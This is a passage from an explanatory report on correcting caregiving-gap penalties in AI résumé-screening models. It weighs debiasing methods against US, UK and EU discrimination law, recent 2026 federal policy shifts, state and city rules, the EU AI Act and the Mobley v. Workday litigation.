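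For hiring, this would mean erasing the gap among applicants with similar experience. In the example above, experience would keep its 3-point effect, and people with gaps would still score 2.4 points lower on average. The developer would need enough people with and without gaps at each level of experience. The X-ray data included only 170 images that showed a tube but no collapsed lung, and the researchers consider their estimate for that group imprecise. Applicants who have a gap but no shortage of experience could be just as rare; the pool of 1,000 has only 12.

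The method would also preserve any excessive weight the model already gives to experience. The employer would have to decide how much experience the job needs, then compare the edited model's scores for applicants with, for example, two, five and ten years. If applicants with two and five years score the same for a job that needs five, the edit has removed too much. If applicants with ten years still score well above those with five, carers can still lose points for lacking experience the job doesn't require.

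## Judging whether a method is legally adequate

No law in the United States, Britain or the EU lists approved ways of correcting a hiring model. An employer that tries to remove a caregiving penalty still has to defend the corrected model's results. If the correction took applicants' sex into account, the employer may have to defend that as well.

### The three steps of a disparate impact claim

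An American applicant who loses an interview over a gap will rarely have evidence that the employer meant to exclude women, so disparate impact is usually her best claim. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on job discrimination, divides such a claim into three steps. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion by the Justice Department's legal advisers, summarises them before attacking how regulators have applied them:

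1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact by sex or another trait in the statute.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related for the position and "consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

In the invented pool of 1,000 applicants, the practice would be the model's negative weight on gaps. A language-model screener has no single weight for gaps, but Title VII lets a court treat a whole decision process as one practice if nobody can separate its parts for analysis.

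For the employer's evidence at the second step, federal testing guidelines call for a correlation between the selection procedure and important elements of job performance. A model's accuracy at predicting callbacks doesn't establish this correlation, because it shows only that the model agrees with recruiters.

The methods in earlier sections matter most at the third step, because each one is a possible less discriminatory alternative. Suppose the applicant's expert retrains the model with the gap included and then sets the gap to the same value for everyone. Women and men in the pool now have equal chances. The employer objects that the new model is less effective because it picks slightly fewer of the people past employers called back. The applicant replies that it picks fewer of them only because those employers penalised gaps. The court has to decide what "effective" means before it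 can compare the models, and an employer with no performance data will struggle to show that its version is better.

### The four-fifths rule

For the first step, federal agencies have long used a rough test from the Code of Federal Regulations' *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978). The agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four fifths of the highest group's rate, but generally not if it is above.

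Employers in the pool pass the four-fifths rule with a ratio of 0.89 (13 ÷ 14.6), although they called back applicants with a gap only a third as often as everyone else. The rule compares groups defined by race, sex or ethnicity, so it does not cover the difference between applicants with and without gaps.

A much harsher penalty would also pass. If employers rejected every applicant with a gap, they would call back 12% of women and 14.4% of men, a ratio of 0.83. With the original penalty, the ratio would fall below 0.8 only if about a third of the women had gaps and the men's share stayed at 4%.

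Passing is not a defence in itself, because under the Guidelines a smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant. Chance could easily produce a 1.6-point difference among 1,000 applicants. With 7,000 applicants and the same callback rates, the difference would be roughly at the threshold of statistical significance, and the two sides would then argue over whether it matters in practice.

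The Supreme Court also rejected a "bottom line" defence in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982). Connecticut used a written test to decide who could be considered for promotion to supervisor. Black candidates passed at 68% of the white rate, but the state then promoted 22.9% of the Black candidates and 13.5% of the white ones. The Court held, by five votes to four, that Black candidates' higher promotion rate did not excuse the test, because the law protects each person who failed it.

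*Teal* could help women with gaps when a model favours women in general, as many recent models seem to. Men and women may have equal final callback rates, but 20% of the women in the pool and only 4% of the men have a gap, a difference that chance could not plausibly explain. An employer could answer that the test in *Teal* eliminated people outright, while its own model only subtracts points.

### Indirect discrimination in Britain and the EU

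British and EU courts use no fixed ratio. *Seymour-Smith*, a leading case, concerned a rule that British employees needed two years' service before they could claim unfair dismissal. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met this condition, a ratio of 0.89, the same as in the pool. In 1999 the European Court of Justice doubted that this difference was large enough, but added that a smaller one could count if it persisted for years. A majority of the House of Lords found in 2000 that it had persisted, although they accepted the government's justification for the rule.

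Under later legislation, the simpler test is whether a practice puts women at a "particular disadvantage". *Dobson v North Cumbria* (2021) requires British tribunals to accept without proof that women carry more of the burden of childcare. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), the UK Supreme Court held that people who failed a promotion test did not have to explain why their group tended to fail it. That should help an applicant challenge a model whose reasoning nobody can inspect. The European Court of Justice had gone further in *Danfoss* (1989), holding that if women earn less on average under a pay system too opaque to understand, the employer has to prove that the system does not discriminate.

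The difference from US law matters most when an employer has to justify its method. A British or EU employer must show that it has a legitimate aim and that its method is a proportionate way to pursue it, meaning appropriate and reasonably necessary. The employer has to explain why a less harmful method would not work, whereas an American applicant has to prove that one would. Wanting people with current skills is a legitimate aim, but taking points off for every gap is a crude way to pursue it if a short skills test would work.

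Experience is easier to justify. In *Cadman* (2006), a case about pay, the European Court of Justice held that employers usually need no special evidence to reward length of service, because experience generally helps people do their jobs better. The employer must prove that this is true of a particular job only if an employee raises serious doubts about it. A court might extend that reasoning to total experience in hiring, but less easily to an unbroken work history.

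### The federal retreat from disparate impact

US regulators have almost stopped using disparate impact. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that Executive Order 14281, issued in April 2025, led the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, to drop the theory.

The Justice Department presents its opinion of 9 June 2026 as helping to implement that order. The Office of Legal Counsel concludes that the EEOC's approach is unconstitutional because it pressures employers to make decisions by race. It would keep disparate impact only as a way to detect probable intentional discrimination, and it reads each of the three steps in the employer's favour:

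| Step | Reading in the Guidelines and older cases | Reading in the 2026 opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Disparity | Unequal selection rates are strong initial evidence | The applicant must prove that the specific practice caused them |
| Business necessity | The employer needs evidence that the practice relates to job performance | A rational or helpful link to a valid business purpose is enough |
| Alternative | The applicant shows a workable option with less impact | The option must work equally well, including on cost, and reasonable doubt favours the employer |

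A caregiving penalty would probably survive the second step under the new reading, because the employer would only have to say that recent practice is helpful. The third step helps the applicant a little more. The opinion accepts that refusing an alternative with no downside makes a discriminatory motive more likely. An employer would therefore be in a weak position, even under the Justice Department's reading, if it already had a corrected model, found that it worked as well as the old one, and kept using the old one.

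Jackson Walker's *Disparate Impact Under Fire* explains that the opinion does not bind courts or change any statute. The same is true of the EEOC's plans, which are a statement of intent, according to Ogletree Deakins, another law firm. An applicant has to file a charge with the EEOC before suing under Title VII, but she can sue even if the agency declines to act. Former EEOC chair Burrows argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that the legality of any screening tool still depends on whether it measures what the job requires. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) reports that other former agency leaders have called the opinion a risk to employers, who could rely on it and then lose in court.

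Courts may still adopt the Justice Department's view. The department's opinion relies heavily on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court read a similar requirement into part of the Voting Rights Act. Most of the opinion's constitutional argument concerns race, however, and the Constitution gives the government somewhat more room to classify people by sex than by race. The opinion does not cover disparate impact claims about age.

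The federal government is moving to withdraw the Guidelines. OPM, the federal personnel agency, removed them from its hiring rules at the end of July 2026 but kept the requirement that selection methods be job-related. The Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate impact cases in August, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. In October the EEOC sent its proposal to withdraw the Guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The EEOC had not published a final withdrawal by early December, so the four-fifths rule was still formally in place.

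Withdrawing the Guidelines would help employers in some ways, but it would also remove a protection, since many have relied on the Guidelines to show a court that they validated a test properly.

### State and city rules

State law now matters more than federal policy for many employers. California's regulations make anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant to a discrimination claim or defence. A court can consider how good, recent and broad the testing was, what it found and how the employer responded, so an employer that found bias and ignored it might be worse off than one that never tested. California doesn't require employers to test, and testing doesn't guarantee a successful defence.

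Illinois bans employers from using AI that has discriminatory effects and requires them to tell applicants when they use AI in hiring, but it doesn't require them to test their tools. In December 2025, New Jersey adopted regulations that explain disparate impact under its own discrimination law and apply it to automated hiring tools. Neither state's rules depend on what the EEOC does with its Guidelines.

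Colorado's 2024 AI law would have gone further by requiring regular impact assessments and reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Legislators postponed it, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new law relies mainly on notices, explanations of adverse decisions and human review.

Connecticut's SB 5 took effect on 1 October 2026. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that the law stops employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims, and calls it the strictest such provision in any state. The law may change less than that suggests, because an employer that chose a screening tool would already have struggled to blame the software.

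The best-known testing requirement is New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023. An employer using an automated tool must have had an independent bias audit within the past year and must publish a summary. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity and by combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio and doesn't require results for caregivers, even though the city's human rights law protects them. An employer with the pool's callback rates could publish a ratio of 0.89 and comply.

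Mills reports that penalties run up to $1,500 per violation per day, but the city has rarely imposed them. In December 2025 the state comptroller published an audit of the agency responsible. City staff had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act classes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Its developer must manage risks, examine the training data for biases likely to lead to discrimination, keep technical documentation and design the system so that people can oversee it. An employer using the system must assign someone competent to oversee it, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it is in use. These duties were to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December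 2027. Existing discrimination law applies in the meantime.

The Act sets no numerical threshold for bias. A developer could document a large caregiving penalty thoroughly and still leave the employer liable for indirect discrimination.

EU data protection law normally restricts the use of what it calls special categories of data, such as ethnicity, health and sexual orientation. The AI Act lets developers of high-risk systems process such data to detect and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and synthetic or anonymised data would not work. They must limit access to the data, avoid passing it on and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

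Neither sex nor a career gap is special category data, so a developer can record both under the ordinary data protection rules. The reason for a gap may be special category data, however, because it can reveal someone's health. "Left work to care for a disabled son" reveals the son's health, and "recovering from surgery" reveals the applicant's. A developer who needs to distinguish types of gap could store a broad code, such as "family care", and leave out the details.

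### Mobley v. Workday

*Mobley v. Workday* is a closely watched American case on hiring software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday in 2023 after employers using its software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. Workday does not employ the people it screens, but in July 2024 the court allowed disparate impact claims to continue on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. The court dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination.

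In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join an age discrimination collective action against Workday. In June 2026 she refused to dismiss claims under California law because Workday has its headquarters there (Law360, *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*). The California claims could become much more important if federal courts narrow disparate impact under Title VII, since California's law is separate.

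On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and to reject proposed nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises both filings. Workday argues that for most of those who joined, there is no evidence its AI features scored them. It also points out that each customer decides which features to switch on and which applicants to reject. The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the software discriminated.

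One of Workday's arguments looks weak. Workday notes that applicants in the lawsuit reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. But people join a lawsuit about rejection because employers rejected them, so their accounts would look alike whether or not the software made rejection more likely. A useful comparison would need the success rates of all applicants at both sets of employers, adjusted for the jobs and the applicants' qualifications.

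Bias is harder to test for when nobody records the relevant trait. Workday says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data Workday had handed over contained no ages. A woman challenging a caregiving penalty would face the same obstacle, since few employers keep a searchable record of career gaps. She might have to reconstruct them from thousands of résumés.

A win for the plaintiffs in *Mobley*, which is not about caregiving, could establish who is responsible when a supplier's model penalises gaps. It would not establish that gaps are a proxy for sex. For now, an employer that buys a screening tool should assume that it is responsible, and that the supplier may be too.

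### When correcting for sex becomes discrimination

When an employer fixes a disparity, the people who lose out can sue. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done much better than Black and Hispanic ones. Firefighters who had done well sued. The Supreme Court held 5–4 that the city had discriminated against them because of their race. To discard the results lawfully, the city needed a "strong basis in evidence" that keeping them would have made it liable for disparate impact.

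Minority candidates had passed at about half the white rate, far below the four-fifths threshold, but the Court held that this disparity was not enough by itself. The city also needed strong evidence that the exam was not job-related or that the city had refused an equally good alternative. A federal appeals court later applied *Ricci* to sex discrimination in *United States v. Brennan* (2011).

Since 1991, Title VII has also specifically banned adjusting scores on employment tests, or using different cutoffs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. No court seems to have settled whether a model's résumé score is an "employment related test", but an employer would be unwise to assume that it isn't. Separate cutoffs for women and men, which Lipton and colleagues proved to be the most accurate way to equalise selection rates, are therefore the least legally safe method.

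Employers once had more room to take sex into account through voluntary affirmative action. In *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), the Supreme Court let a California county promote a woman who had scored 73 in an interview over a man who had scored 75, into a job category that had no women. The decision still stands, but the Office of Legal Counsel argues that recent cases have undermined such decisions. The EEOC has also withdrawn its affirmative action guidelines. DirectEmployers (2026), an employers' association, warns that companies can no longer cite good-faith reliance on those guidelines for actions taken since the withdrawal.

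A correction based on the gap carries much less legal risk than one based on sex. Setting every applicant's gap to the same value treats women and men alike, and it helps the 20 men in the pool who have gaps as well as the 100 women. A lower cutoff for people with gaps doesn't use sex either, but it would be harder to justify to someone without a gap who narrowly missed the regular cutoff.

The employer's reason still matters. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that even a neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance, and the same argument could be made about sex. An employer has a good answer if it drops caregiving gaps from its model because it has no evidence that they predict performance, but not if its internal emails include "we need 50% women on the shortlist". In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court distinguished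 between knowing that a rule will hurt women and adopting it for that reason. An employer that merely knows women will benefit from a correction can rely on the same distinction.

The timing of a change also matters. New Haven discarded its exam results after scoring the candidates, who could see what they were losing. In *Maraschiello v. City of Buffalo* (2013), an appeals court found that *Ricci* did not prevent a city from replacing an outdated police exam as part of a general overhaul. An employer is safer if it tests and corrects a model on past applications and settles on a final version before scoring new applicants.

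British and EU law do not give employers much more freedom. A British employer may prefer a woman when she and a man are equally qualified and women are under-represented or disadvantaged, but not as a routine policy. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), the European Court of Justice ruled against a Swedish scheme that gave university posts to less qualified candidates of the under-represented sex. Both systems allow tie-breaks, but neither would allow a model to add a standing bonus to women's scores.

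### Using sex only in training

Several methods use applicants' sex to build the model but not to score anyone. Legal scholars disagree about whether this counts as disparate treatment, and no US court appears to have decided.

The majority in *Ricci* accepted that an employer may consider how to design a fair test before giving it, which supports allowing the use of a protected trait to build a model. The finished model gives a man and a woman with identical résumés the same score, so nobody's score changes because of sex. Pauline Kim argued in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022) that many uses of a protected trait in building a model are not discrimination, because nobody has a right to the ranking an unfair model would have produced.

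Opponents reply that training can make a model favour women even if it doesn't use applicants' sex as an input. In Lipton and colleagues' simulated example, the model rewarded long hair because more women had it. A short-haired applicant rejected under that model could fairly say that the employer had chosen its weights because of their effect on women. The Office of Legal Counsel's view of neutral changes with a racial purpose would cover this, but the courts have not adopted that view consistently. One authority the office cites is Justice Samuel Alito's 2024 dissent from the Supreme Court's refusal to review a ruling that had upheld a Virginia school's neutral admissions policy.

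The two sides are partly arguing about different methods. A developer who trains with sex included and then neutralises it aims to stop sex from influencing scores and sets no target for the number of women. This seems fairly easy to defend. A constraint that forces equal selection rates sets a target, and the model will use whatever features help meet it. Jason Bent concluded in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (2020) that the law left room for such methods as a form of affirmative action. It probably leaves less room now.

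An employer that calculates callback rates by sex has not yet treated anyone differently, and its legal risk depends on how it uses the results.

Employers rarely need the legally riskier methods to address a caregiving penalty. Methods that deal with the gap directly don't need to use sex in scoring and usually don't need it in training. Constraints based on sex can also leave the penalty intact.

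### How each method compares

These assessments assume that the employer has no evidence linking gaps to poor performance. The disparate impact entries use the traditional reading of Title VII, because the Justice Department's reading would make most of these claims hard to win.

| Method | US disparate treatment | US disparate impact | EU and UK indirect discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting the gap | Low risk | Weak defence, since other features can restore the penalty | Weak, for the same reason |
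| Training with the gap, then setting one value for everyone | Low risk | Strong if the records of gaps are complete | Strong, but the weight on experience may need justifying |
| Removing or capping revealing features | Low risk if job relevance is the reason | Good if a new classifier can no longer find the gap | Good, especially a cap tied to the job's needs |
| Training on résumé pairs with and without a gap | Low risk | Depends on which details the pairs change | Same |
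| Equal callback rates by gap | Low to moderate, depending on purpose | Removes the gap's effect, but may override real differences in experience | Probably acceptable if proportionate |
| Equal callback rates by sex, with sex used only in training | Disputed | Narrows the disparity but can leave the gap penalty | Doubtful if it favours weaker candidates |
| Separate cutoffs for women and men | Almost certainly unlawful | Does not excuse the disparate treatment | Unlawful beyond tie-breaks |
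| Telling a language model to ignore gaps | Low risk | Weak without test results | Weak without test results |
| Editing a gap direction out of a language model | Low risk | Untested | Untested |

An edit that removes a gender direction is harder to classify legally. It makes the model treat women and men more alike, which is the law's purpose, but it does so by adjusting the representation of each résumé according to how strongly the model associates it with men or women. An applicant who lost points could argue that the employer altered the score on the basis of sex. The stronger argument is probably that the employer removed an advantage the applicant should never have had.

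### What a careful employer would keep

California requires employers to keep data from automated hiring systems for four years. In June 2026, federal officials renewed the Guidelines' record-keeping requirements through June 2029, according to DirectEmployers, which advises federal contractors to keep collecting applicants' demographic details. A month later, the EEOC (2026) proposed ending the separate reports that employers file on the make-up of their workforce. An employer that stops collecting demographic data will be unable to show that its model treats women and men equally.

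The most useful evidence would be:

- The exact model, prompt, settings and cutoff in use on each date, including changes made by a supplier. Without these, nobody can rerun the test that matters.
- Every application as the model received it, with the score and the final decision, and a note of whether a recruiter saw the score.
- A job analysis written before screening began, stating how much experience the job needs, whether it has to be recent and why.
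- Any evidence that the model's scores predict job performance. Agreement with recruiters should be labelled as such.
- Gaps coded by length, broad reason and whether they have ended, stored with applicants' sex where recruiters and the scoring model can't reach them.
- Callback rates by sex, by gap and by the two combined, with the number of people in each group.
- Results from paired résumés, including the versions that failed, and from a classifier trained to find the gap in the remaining features.
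- The alternatives the employer tried, how well each one worked, what it cost and why the employer chose one over another. This record answers the third step of a US claim and much of the proportionality test in Europe.
- The reason for each correction, written at the time. "We found no evidence that gaps predict performance in this job" is a much safer reason than a target for the number of women, provided it is true.
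- What the employer did after a bad result, and when.

Some of these records could help an applicant win a lawsuit against the employer. Before running the tests, an employer should therefore decide what results would lead it to change the model. It should also involve a lawyer in setting up the tests, because legal privilege may protect some of the analysis, though it usually won't protect the underlying data.
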